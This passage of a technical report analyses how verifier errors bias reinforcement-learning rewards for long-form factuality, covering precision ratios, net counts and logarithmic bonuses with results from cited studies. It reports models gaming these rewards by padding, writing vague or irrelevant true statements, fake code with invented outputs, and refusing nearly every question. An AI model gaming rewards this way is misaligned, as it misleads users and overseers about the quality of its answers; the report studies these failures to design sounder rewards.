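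A shared error about one claim biases the advantage when only some responses make that claim. Suppose eight responses to a prompt make the same 19 claims, 15 of them true, and five of the eight add another false claim. The verifier always accepts this extra claim but judges the others correctly. A perfect verifier would give the five responses a precision of 15/20, or 0.75, and the other three 15/19, or 0.79. The advantages would be −0.015 and +0.025, and training would make the extra claim rarer. The actual verifier gives the five responses 16/20, or 0.80. Their advantage is +0.004 and that of the other three is −0.007, so training makes the false claim more common.

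When the verifier accepts a false claim that appears in all eight responses, the error cancels in the advantages, so training doesn't remove the claim. If one response omits the claim, it scores 0.79 while the others score 0.80, and the update discourages the omission. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because the verifier makes the same mistake in every response that contains the claim.

Averaging over training steps cancels verdict errors only if new prompts bring new errors. It helps little when the same claim recurs, because the verifier usually repeats its mistake, especially with stored search results. For REINFORCE, Timor and colleagues write the expected squared error of the estimated gradient as a variance divided by the number of sampled trajectories, plus the squared size of the gradient of the reward's bias. More sampling reduces only the first term.

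### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standardisation gives every group's advantages the same spread, even when the responses are equally accurate. Suppose the responses to a prompt have 100 claims each and all have a true precision of 0.80. The strict verifier's noise gives their observed ratios a standard deviation of about 0.04, so standardising multiplies the deviations by about 24. If the true precisions instead have a standard deviation of 0.15, the observed standard deviation is about 0.11 and the multiplier is about 9. The advantages in the first group are as large as those in the second, although they reflect only noise.

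This reduces the benefit long responses get from averaging over claims. The table shows how much of the variance in observed precision ratios comes from true differences, assuming the strict verifier, independent errors and an average precision of 0.80.

| Standard deviation of true precision in the group | 20 claims each | 100 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 37% |
| 0.15 | 52% | 84% |

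Longer responses raise these shares when the responses truly differ in accuracy. When they don't, a group with 100 claims per response gets updates as large as a group with 20, and those updates are entirely noise. Groups with equally accurate responses probably become more common late in training, when the model's samples resemble one another. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the equally accurate group gets advantages of about 0.04 and the other group about 0.11, so the more informative prompt gets more weight.

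*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the effect for rewards based on a single right-or-wrong verdict. After standardisation, the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, σ shrinks as the model improves, which keeps the gap wide. If it rejects some, σ stays above zero even when every answer is right. In the paper's model of training, the share of wrong answers after t steps eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false rejections and 1/t with them. A strict verifier should therefore slow training most in its last stage.

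### Random errors in mathematics and code

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or programming tasks, where an exact checker can measure the effect of training. Nearly all of them give each response a single verdict, so applying their results to rewards built from dozens of claims is an inference. The inference is weakest where response length or the choice of claims matters, because a model writing a biography chooses which claims to make, whereas a mathematics prompt fixes the question.

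Rad and colleagues trained the model Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code and flipped verdicts at chosen rates. Their theory predicts that the model learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. For positive J, it also predicts that noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy. The experiments reproduced the predicted switch from improving to getting worse at J = 0.

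The effect on final accuracy is less clear, though slower learning does lower it when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the runs with J = 0.3 ended at 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

The formula J/σ suggests why false acceptances do more harm here. Suppose 20% of the model's programs are right. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 60% of right ones gives a gap of 0.82, while one that accepts 60% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones gives 0.63. False acceptances add most of the noise because most samples are wrong. In long factual answers, most claims are often true, and then false rejections add more noise, as they do with the strict verifier for A and B. A rule of thumb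 from code about which error to avoid may therefore be wrong for factuality.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran the experiment closest to per-claim verdicts in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on 374 small Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed, which is a precision ratio with n fixed at 3. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns: separately for each test, together for all tests of one response, together for one test across the whole group of responses, or together for the whole group. They drew new flips each time a problem came up.

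| Pattern of flips | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| all tests, whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| one test, whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| all tests, one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| each test separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The untrained models scored 0.487 and 0.609, so training improved scores under every error pattern. In all four patterns, the expected observed reward is the same straight line, 0.1 + 0.8 × the clean reward, so the straight-line test can't distinguish them. Their scores still differ by up to four points. Errors that differ between responses in a group seem to lower scores more than errors the group shares, which is consistent with the baseline cancelling shared errors. But several settings had only one or two training runs, so the ranking is tentative.

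Plesner and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why whole-group flips do little harm. Flipping every result in a group reverses the sign of all its standardised advantages. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so it keeps its sign as long as p is below one half. In the larger set of runs with Qwen3 8B, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean baseline for flip rates up to 20%, stayed within about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the results don't establish that 20% noise is safe.

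Random errors can be very harmful in other set-ups. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study trained for a fixed number of epochs, penalized drift from the starting model and did not limit the size of individual updates. In another, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was still 0.4 for the Llama model, which should only have slowed its learning.

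### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones. They define random errors as those that depend only on whether the answer is right, which is the condition under which the straight-line test holds for rewards of 0 or 1. Systematic errors depend on the prompt and the text of the answer, so their rate can change as the model learns to cause or avoid them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers.

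- Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi note a lower final score for OLMo when the verifier rejected half of the right answers.
- Rejecting right answers that used one common mathematical format also caused only a delay. The models stopped using the format and then learned normally.
- Accepting wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one caused a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly all wrong answers that the model produced, so almost every response earned the full reward and little signal was left.
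- Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word gave results that depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving early. With "python", it wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell close to zero.

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier rarely accepted wrong answers at the start, so an audit on the untrained model's answers can miss the error that later dominates. Egashira and colleagues also found that one error pattern caused collapse while a symmetric version with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau, so the overall error rate doesn't predict the outcome.

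The plateau from near misses seems the most plausible of these failures for factuality, because evidence that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim often misleads verifiers. A model could drift towards claims that resemble the evidence without matching it. False rejections caused only a delay in arithmetic, where the model avoided the rejected format but still had to solve the problem. They may do more harm in a biography, where the model can leave out rejected claims and the loss of content would be permanent.

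The errors of actual verifiers fall between these two kinds. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. The model was trained only once with each verifier, and the two verifiers differed in more than their error rates.

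Cai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 41.1% when rules checked the final answers, but only to 29.6% when a language model judged them.

Cai and colleagues also simulated verifier errors that depend on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones. J was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35), yet the trained model scored 17.6%, lower than the untrained model's 20.3%. Two corrections that assume constant error rates raised the score to 31.2% and 31.9%.

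Each of these corrections applies the same linear function to all responses, so they can't have removed the bias against risky formats. The gain probably came from using a different baseline and not dividing by the group's standard deviation. If so, part of the damage in the uncorrected run came from how GRPO scales noisy rewards, not from the verifier's bias toward certain formats.

### Why the findings disagree

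Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Plesner and colleagues. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang re-checked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were all wrong. The model scored 9.0%, 10.0% and 8.5% lower on three benchmarks than it did with clean data, and it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

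They found a similar loss from human errors. They reviewed the reference queries for 600 database questions and corrected the 62% that needed changes. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Plesner and colleagues draw new errors each time a problem comes up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one epoch will usually have correct ones in the next. Zhu and Kang study wrong reference answers, which stay the same for every response and in every epoch. The wrong answers in their mathematics data also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they trained, and so were mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the clean ones. This is the same kind of error as a verifier accepting a false claim in every rollout, but across a whole dataset.

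The amount of noise also explains some of the disagreement. With 10% of answers wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of about 1.5 points, close to what Plesner and colleagues report at the same rate. The evidence for the word "destructive" comes mainly from data in which most or all answers were wrong. At 50% noise, several improved algorithms, including one of the corrections from Cai and colleagues, did about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3% worse than GRPO with clean data.

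Gupta and Joshi similarly suggest that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

Verifiers for factual claims probably make errors more like those in Zhu and Kang's data than like random flips, because the same page and the same judge tend to produce the same wrong verdict. One kind of reward in the survey also uses many verdicts per response, with a judge marking a medical answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend.

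## Precision ratios

With uniform error rates, the precision ratio S/n passes the straight-line test. That test compares responses the model has already written, but training also changes what the model writes. The model can always add or omit a claim, so the break-even test checks whether one more claim would raise the expected reward.

### The break-even test

Suppose a response has n claims, of which the verifier accepts S, and the model adds another. The ratio becomes (S + x)/(n + 1), where x is 1 if the verifier accepts the new claim and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio therefore changes by

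(x − S/n)/(n + 1).

On average, a new claim raises the ratio only if its chance of acceptance is above the response's current ratio. With a perfect verifier, this means its chance of being true must be above the current precision. A claim that is 80% likely to be true would then lower response A's expected ratio from 0.900 to 0.891 and raise response B's from 0.700 to 0.702.

Now let the verifier make mistakes. It accepts the new claim with probability a + Jq, where q is the probability that the claim is true. The response's existing claims have an average acceptance of a + Jp, where p is their average probability of being true. The a cancels, and the expected change is

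J(q − p)/(n + 1).

If J is positive, this is above zero exactly when q is above p. The strict and lenient verifiers both leave the break-even probability at 90% for A and 70% for B. They only shrink the gain or loss to 65% of what it would be with noise-free verdicts.

This holds only if the error rates are the same for all claims. If the strict verifier accepted just half of the true claims of some hard type, adding a true claim of that type would lower A's expected reward below 0.635.

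### Why the best response is one safe claim

A response's expected precision is the average probability that its claims are true. Of all the claims a model could make about a subject, the one most likely to be true gives the highest expected precision on its own, as does any selection of claims that tie with it. Adding any less likely claim lowers the average.

The incentive to cut claims is also stronger for shorter responses. Removing one false claim raises B's ratio from 0.70 to 0.72, but removing A's only false claim raises its ratio from 0.90 to 1.00.

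Verdict noise does not move this optimum, but it makes it hard to see in individual samples. With the strict verifier, a response consisting of one true claim scores 0.70 on average, higher than A's 0.635, but each one-claim response scores either 1 or 0.

The ratio also gives every claim the same weight, regardless of how informative the claim is. A model that is unsure what year a singer joined an opera company can instead state that she performed in operas. The number of claims stays the same and the expected ratio rises.

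### Adding one to the denominator

Chen and colleagues use S/(n + 1) as the precision term of their reward, to avoid dividing by zero when a response has no claims. This is equivalent to using the plain ratio S/n with one extra claim that the verifier always rejects. The extra claim can lower the ratio a lot in a short response but very little in a long one.

| Response (perfect verifier) | S/n | S/(n+1) |
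|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, true | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Response A: 10 claims, 9 true | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 claims, 18 true | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 40 claims, 36 true | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Response B: 40 claims, 28 true | 0.70 | 0.68 |

A single certain claim now earns much less than A. At a fixed precision, longer responses earn slightly more, as Amatya and colleagues also point out.

With a perfect verifier, the break-even probability for adding a claim equals the response's current reward under either rule, so the rewards in the table are also the break-even probabilities. If a response has one claim that is certain to be true, the break-even probability is 100% under the plain ratio and 50% under the smoothed ratio. For response A, it is 90% and 82%, respectively.

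Smoothing makes the threshold slightly sensitive to verdict noise, because the extra claim always counts as rejected while the verifier sometimes accepts real false claims. Noise lowers the threshold by a/(J(n + 1)). For A, the threshold drops from 82% to 81% with the strict verifier and to 78% with the lenient one. After a single certain claim, the lenient verifier lowers it from 50% to 27%.

Smoothing removes the one-claim optimum but still favours safe claims. Suppose a model could make 10 claims that are 98% likely to be true, 15 that are 85% likely and 15 that are 60% likely, and that the verifier is perfect. Under the plain ratio, making one of the safest claims earns the same expected reward as making all ten. Under the smoothed ratio, making all ten is best, with an expected reward of 9.8/11, or 0.89. Adding an 85% claim would lower this reward, so the model does best to leave out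 the other thirty, omitting about 22 true claims to avoid about 8 false ones.

A model with only two claims at 98%, by contrast, has a reward of 0.65 after stating them. The 85% claims would raise that reward, so the model would add all fifteen before stopping at the 60% ones. Smoothing therefore helps most when the model has few high-confidence claims. When it has many, the smoothed ratio behaves almost like the plain one, except that adding more claims at 98% always raises the reward, and generic true statements are an easy way to do that.

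### Responses with no claims

A refusal, or an answer too vague to contain a checkable statement, has S = 0 and n = 0, so its precision is undefined. Whoever computes the score has to pick a value, and that choice can determine the result.

Amatya and colleagues report that FAITH scored 0.101 on general instructions with empty answers counted as zero and 0.781 with them excluded, which implies that only about 13% of its answers contained any claim. If empty answers had counted as fully precise, the same outputs would have scored about 0.97. The untrained model scored 0.618 with empty answers counted as zero, so FAITH looks far worse or far better than no training, depending on the convention.

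*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a response with no claims as correct when measuring the share of fully accurate responses. On biography prompts, this share rose from 5% to about 44% for one of their models. In a manual check, they found that the trained versions of this model refused about 30% of the questions. If those refusals contained no claims, they account for most of the 44%.

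In training, the convention sets the price of refusing. Let c be the reward for an empty response under the plain ratio. Making a first claim pays only if a + Jq is above c, so the break-even probability is

(c − a)/J.

Verifier errors move this threshold. With c = 0.5 and a perfect verifier, the model should answer if its claim is at least 50% likely to be true. The threshold rises to 69% with the strict verifier and falls to 31% with the lenient one. These errors cancel out when the model decides whether to add a claim to an existing answer, but not when it decides whether to answer at all.

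With c = 0, guessing is always at least as good as refusing. The smoothed ratio sets c = 0 automatically, because 0/(0 + 1) is 0. With the lenient verifier, it gives a single, certainly false claim an average reward of 0.15 and an honest refusal 0. With c = 1, no claim can score higher than a refusal. A trainer could also drop empty responses from the group, which has the same effect as giving each one the mean reward of the non-empty responses, so the update neither encourages nor discourages refusing.

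A fixed reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse almost every question, depending on the training set-up. KnowRL, a reward for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. In four of the runs that Amatya and colleagues trained with this reward, refusals reached 97% to 100% by the end. In a fifth run, which combined an initial round of supervised training with a lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

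### Preference training on precision rankings

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* is an early example of offline training on precision. The researchers sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They ranked the responses by FActScore and trained on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

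The table compares the models before and after this step, in average claims per response on new people and conditions.

| Model and task | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 0.57 → 0.81 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 0.70 → 0.90 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
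| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 0.64 → 0.78 |

The number of correct claims rose in every row, so the models did not collapse towards a single safe claim, although the total number of claims fell in three of the four rows. Human raters confirmed the gain for Llama-1, measuring a rise in its accuracy on biographies from 0.58 to 0.85.

The offline set-up probably explains why the models kept their detail. All the training pairs came from paragraph-length answers that the original model had sampled, and hardly any of those would have consisted of one claim, so the ranking had little chance to reward such answers. GPT-4 did rate the trained model's answers as less conversational than the original's for 77.5% of the Llama-1 questions it compared.

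The same work also tested a score that needs no reference text. The method turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a language model, and uses the share of answers that agree as the model's confidence in the claim. The response's score is the average confidence over its claims, so the break-even test applies to a claim's confidence instead of its truth. On biographies, the number of correct claims fell by 23% for Llama-1 and 7% for Llama-2.

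*FLAME* moved from single tasks to general instructions. It trained Llama-2 70B on response pairs ranked by precision, but only for prompts that ask for facts, and added separate pairs ranked by instruction following. It discarded a precision pair if the two responses differed too much in instruction following. These choices limit how much helpfulness the model can lose in gaining precision.

Training on precision pairs alone made the model's answers more accurate on all three test sets. Their average length fell by about 5% on biographies and rose by more than 20% on the two sets of general fact-seeking prompts. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to everyday instructions, this model won 40.8% of comparisons against one trained on instruction following alone. Training on both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 51.7%. It also cut erroneous claims by 13%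 to 17% and length by 4% to 8% on the three test sets, with little change in the number of correct claims.

*FLAME* omits FActScore's usual penalty for responses with fewer than ten facts, on the assumption that AlpacaEval already covers missing detail. Its reported precision is therefore the plain ratio of supported facts to total facts, and the AlpacaEval win rate is the only check on answers with too little detail. Amatya and colleagues later reproduced the gain in factuality but did not confirm the claim that it came without a loss of helpfulness.

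Later work is more critical of precision as a training target. *FLAME* reports that training for factuality alone, as in the 2023 study, makes a model worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues write that optimizing precision tends to make responses shorter and less detailed. When they trained a model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled responses, its average precision rose by 10.9 points and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per response. Selection noise favors short responses and would produce such a drop, although the training also taught the model to reason before answering. Another round of DPO, on pairs of similar length, raised the count to 25.7, but the model then won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original.

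Online training can change a model more than offline training because the model can reach responses that the original would never have written. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a VeriScore reward, apparently the share of supported claims. The share of wrong claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. They describe models exploiting this reward by writing correct but irrelevant statements or by replacing informative details with trivially true generalities. DPO on length-matched pairs ranked by precision had smaller effects on both measures, lowering the error rate to 53.4% and the AlpacaEval score to 53.0.

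Another reward tested was the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. This removes the penalty for true claims that the search fails to support, but it keeps the incentive to choose safe claims, and the model still learned to write less relevant statements.

Two other online experiments gave more mixed results. In an ablation by Chen and colleagues, smoothed precision alone raised the number of supported claims per response, but a judge model preferred the original model's answers more often. Wang and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward for long answers and compared it with S/n in an appendix. S/n gave slightly higher accuracy per claim but improved the share of fully accurate responses less. Their reward also includes a penalty for uninformative answers, so this comparison doesn't test S/n alone.

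### When saying less is right

A shorter answer can be better when a model knows little about the subject. In *FLAME*, the instruction-following model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew with many false statements, while the model that had also trained on precision pairs wrote a shorter one. Both models gave detailed and mostly correct answers about the well-known actor Ji Sung. In these examples, precision training shortened the answer only where the model lacked knowledge, as its defenders would hope.

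The published counts allow a rough check of how often the omitted claims were false. The table covers four biography comparisons in which training lowered the number of supported claims.

| Training | Supported claims lost | Unsupported claims lost | Supported share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-ranked pairs, Llama-1 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 26% |
| Confidence-ranked pairs, Llama-2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 22% |
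| *FLAME*, precision pairs only | 1.3 | 2.9 | 31% |
| *FLAME*, precision pairs added to instruction pairs | 0.9 | 4.7 | 16% |

In each case, the models dropped two to five unsupported claims for every supported one. These are net changes, so they don't show where a model replaced one claim with another, and some of the unsupported claims will have been true. The ratios still suggest that the models mostly dropped claims that a reader is better off without.

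If a true claim benefits the reader by g and a false one harms them by l, a claim is worth including when its probability of being true is above l/(g + l) and worth omitting when it is below. That threshold is 50% if a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, and 80% if it does four times as much. It doesn't depend on the other claims in the response. Under the precision ratio, however, the threshold is the average probability that the response's claims are true, so it rises as the model knows more about the subject.

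The defence therefore holds for subjects the model knows poorly, where most of the omitted claims would fall below any reasonable threshold, but not for subjects it knows well. Under either ratio, a model with ten claims at 98% does best by omitting claims at 85%, though a reader with an 80% threshold would want them. The defence also fails when the model omits a claim because the verifier tends to reject that type, or replaces a claim with a generic one.

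*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to include as much content as possible while meeting a required share of correct facts, which is given as an input. It creates training examples by removing only as much low-confidence content as needed to meet each requirement. For the model with 40 possible claims, a required precision of 0.85 would allow 30 claims, made up of all 25 at 98% and 85% plus five at 60%, whereas the smoothed ratio stops at ten. In experiments, the method gave more informative answers than the baselines at the same level of factuality. When complete accuracy was required, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none of the baselines' outputs.

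## Supported-claim counts and bonuses for detail

Under a precision ratio, whether another claim raises the reward depends on the rest of the answer, so a well-informed model does best to leave out claims that a reader would want. With a count, each claim adds its own amount to the reward whatever else the answer contains. However, the verifier's errors no longer cancel out, so answer length depends on both error rates, not only on J.

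### Counting every supported claim

The simplest count is S itself. One more claim raises the expected count by its chance of acceptance, a + Jq, where q is the probability that the claim is true. This is never negative, so there is no break-even probability, and the model gains from every claim it can fit into the response. With the strict verifier, a true claim adds 0.70 on average and a false claim adds a = 0.05. With the lenient one, they add 0.95 and 0.30.

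With the lenient verifier, a response of 101 invented claims has an expected count of 30.3, slightly more than response B gets for 28 true claims and 12 false ones. With the strict verifier, a response would need more than 400 invented claims to match B, which is more than most length limits allow.

VeriScore accepts near-duplicate claims, so paraphrasing a true sentence can also raise the reward almost as much as adding a new fact.

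Subtracting a·n from the count removes the length term from the advantage, as shown earlier, but it doesn't stop padding. A certainly false claim then adds nothing to the reward on average, but a claim that is 10% likely to be true still adds 0.065. To discourage bad claims, their expected contribution to the reward has to be negative.

### Subtracting the unsupported claims

The net count is the number of supported claims minus the number of unsupported ones, S − (n − S) = 2S − n. An accepted claim adds 1 and a rejected one takes away 1, so a new claim changes the expected reward by

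2(a + Jq) − 1.

This is above zero when the chance of acceptance is above one half, that is, when q is above

(0.5 − a)/J.

With an error-free verifier, the break-even probability is 0.50. With the strict verifier it is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69, and with the lenient one 0.20/0.65, or 0.31. The formula is equivalent to 0.5 + (b − a)/(2J), so the break-even probability stays at 0.50 if the verifier rejects true claims at the same rate as it accepts false ones, however noisy it is. It rises above 0.50 when the false-rejection rate is higher and falls below 0.50 when the false-acceptance rate is higher.

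The example pair shows how far this can go. The total reward is the number of claims times the average value of a claim.

| | Perfect verifier | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Average value per claim, A | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Average value per claim, B | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Expected net count, A (10 claims) | 8 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
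| Expected net count, B (40 claims) | 16 | 0.4 | 20.4 |

With a perfect verifier, B scores twice as high as A. The lenient verifier widens that lead, and the strict one reverses it. B's claims are 70% likely to be true, barely above the strict verifier's threshold, so all forty together earn less than half a point. The two verifiers have the same J and give the same expected advantages under the precision ratio, but the net count encourages truncation when a verifier mostly errs by rejecting true claims and padding when it mostly errs by accepting false ones.

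The reversal holds on average, but individual scorings vary a lot. If errors are independent, the strict verifier puts A ahead in roughly 59% of scorings and B ahead in 28%, and the rest are ties. The lenient verifier almost never puts A ahead.

The effect is stronger for a model with less knowledge. If every claim it could make is 65% likely to be true, each claim lowers the reward by 0.055 on average under the strict verifier. An empty response then gets the highest expected reward, although most of the omitted claims would be true. If every claim is only 35% likely to be true, each one raises the reward by 0.055 on average under the lenient verifier, so the response with the highest expected reward is as long as possible and mostly false.

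The published error rates for VeriScore cover nearly this whole range. Pooled rates derived from the audit by Amatya and colleagues give a break-even probability of 0.72 on biographies and 0.54 on general instructions. Zheng and colleagues measured a false-support rate of 0.55 on one benchmark, and at that rate even a claim certain to be false earns a positive reward on average, 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A trainer who hasn't measured a and b on the model's own output therefore can't tell whether the net count will shorten or lengthen its answers.

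If the verifier accepts at most half of the true claims of some hard type, no claim of that type can earn a positive reward on average, even one the model is certain of.

The net count does handle refusals consistently. An empty response scores 0 without a special convention, and the first claim must meet the same threshold as the fortieth.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

The two weights can differ. If a supported claim adds g to the reward and an unsupported one subtracts l, a claim breaks even when its chance of acceptance is t = l/(g + l), which corresponds to a probability of truth of (t − a)/J. With a perfect verifier, this probability equals t, the reader's threshold from the previous section. A weighted net count can therefore match a reader's preferences exactly, which neither precision ratio can do.

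Errors in the verdicts break the match, but a trainer who knows a and b can restore it by setting the penalty so that t = a + Jq*, where q* is the threshold the reader wants.

| Threshold the reader wants | Penalty per unsupported claim, perfect verifier | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The penalties are relative to a reward of 1 for each supported claim. For the 80% reader, the penalty needed with the strict verifier is a third of the clean penalty, because that verifier already penalizes many true claims.

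*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used a training reward of +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. With error-free verdicts, adding a claim breaks even when it has a 0.60 probability of being correct. The strict verifier would raise this threshold to 0.85, and the lenient one would lower it to 0.46.

FActScore was too slow to score responses during training, so the researchers used it to label a set of responses and trained a reward model to predict each response's total. They compared two reward models, a standard one trained on responses written by GPT-3.5 and a conservative one trained on responses written by Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model it was built on. A model's own answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so the conservative reward model learned to predict low scores on those subjects,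 while the standard one vastly overestimated them.

| Share of facts that are true | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Kang and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards do more harm than underestimated ones, because crediting an incorrect fact teaches the model to write more of them. The break-even calculation gives the same direction for this effect, since false acceptances lower the threshold. It also implies that a strict judge should lead the model to write fewer true claims, but that didn't happen in this experiment. The two trained models produced about the same number of true facts, and the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones.

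One likely reason is that the conservative model was strict only where the writer knew little, so it had few true claims to reject. A verifier that rejects 30% of true claims everywhere also rejects them on subjects the writer knows well. The conservative model had also trained on text closer to what it later scored, so strictness was not the only difference between the two reward models.

The same work varied the reward for abstaining on short questions. A correct answer earned +2, a wrong one −3, and abstaining either −3 or 0. As multiple-choice questions became less familiar, the model that received −3 for abstaining shifted toward random guessing, which loses only 1.75 on average with four options. The model that received 0 increasingly abstained. The second set-up is closer to scoring long answers by the net count, where leaving out a claim also earns 0.

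### A logarithmic bonus on top of precision

A logarithmic bonus, log(1+S), rewards detail but adds less for each further claim. Raising S by one adds log((S+2)/(S+1)), or roughly 1/(S+1), so the first accepted claim adds 0.69, the tenth 0.10 and the thirtieth 0.03. Used alone, the bonus would have the same flaw as S, because adding claims never lowers it. Adding it with weight λ to a precision term lowers the chance of acceptance that a new claim needs to raise the expected reward.

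Take the smoothed ratio S/(n+1) plus λ·log(1+S). One more claim raises the expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above

[S/(n+1)] / [1 + λ(n+2)·log((S+2)/(S+1))].

Without the bonus, the denominator is 1 and the threshold is the current smoothed ratio. If the verifier accepts 17 of a response's 25 claims, that ratio is 17/26, or 0.65. A bonus weight of 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.64, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 0.57.

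| Response | Bonus for one more accepted claim, before weighting | Threshold, λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A: 10 claims, 9 accepted | 0.095 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 25 claims, 17 accepted | 0.054 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Response B: 40 claims, 28 accepted | 0.034 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 100 claims, 68 accepted | 0.014 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The bonus for each added claim shrinks as a response gets longer, but the precision lost by adding a doubtful claim shrinks at the same rate, so the shift in the threshold hardly changes. For very long responses in which the verifier accepts a share s of the claims, the threshold approaches s²/(s + λ). The logarithm therefore doesn't stop padding on its own. If a model has an endless supply of claims as acceptable as those it has already made, each one still raises the reward slightly.

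A moderate weight can fix the main fault of the precision ratio. In the earlier example of a model with 10 claims at 98%, 15 at 85% and 15 at 60%, the smoothed ratio alone is highest when the model states only the first ten, and a weight of 0.01 doesn't change that. With a perfect verifier, any weight between about 0.05 and 0.4 makes the reward highest when the model includes the 85% claims and omits the 60% ones, as a reader with an 80% threshold would choose.

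Noise lowers the upper end of this window. The thresholds in the table are chances of acceptance, and when J is 0.65, a 0.08 shift in acceptance corresponds to a 0.13 shift in the probability of truth. In the same example, the 60% claims start to raise the expected reward at a weight of about 0.25 with the strict verifier and 0.21 with the lenient one.

### A three-part reward

The reward that Chen and colleagues designed in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is the best-documented use of this bonus. They score a response as

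S/(n+1) + λ·log(1+S) + μ·w,

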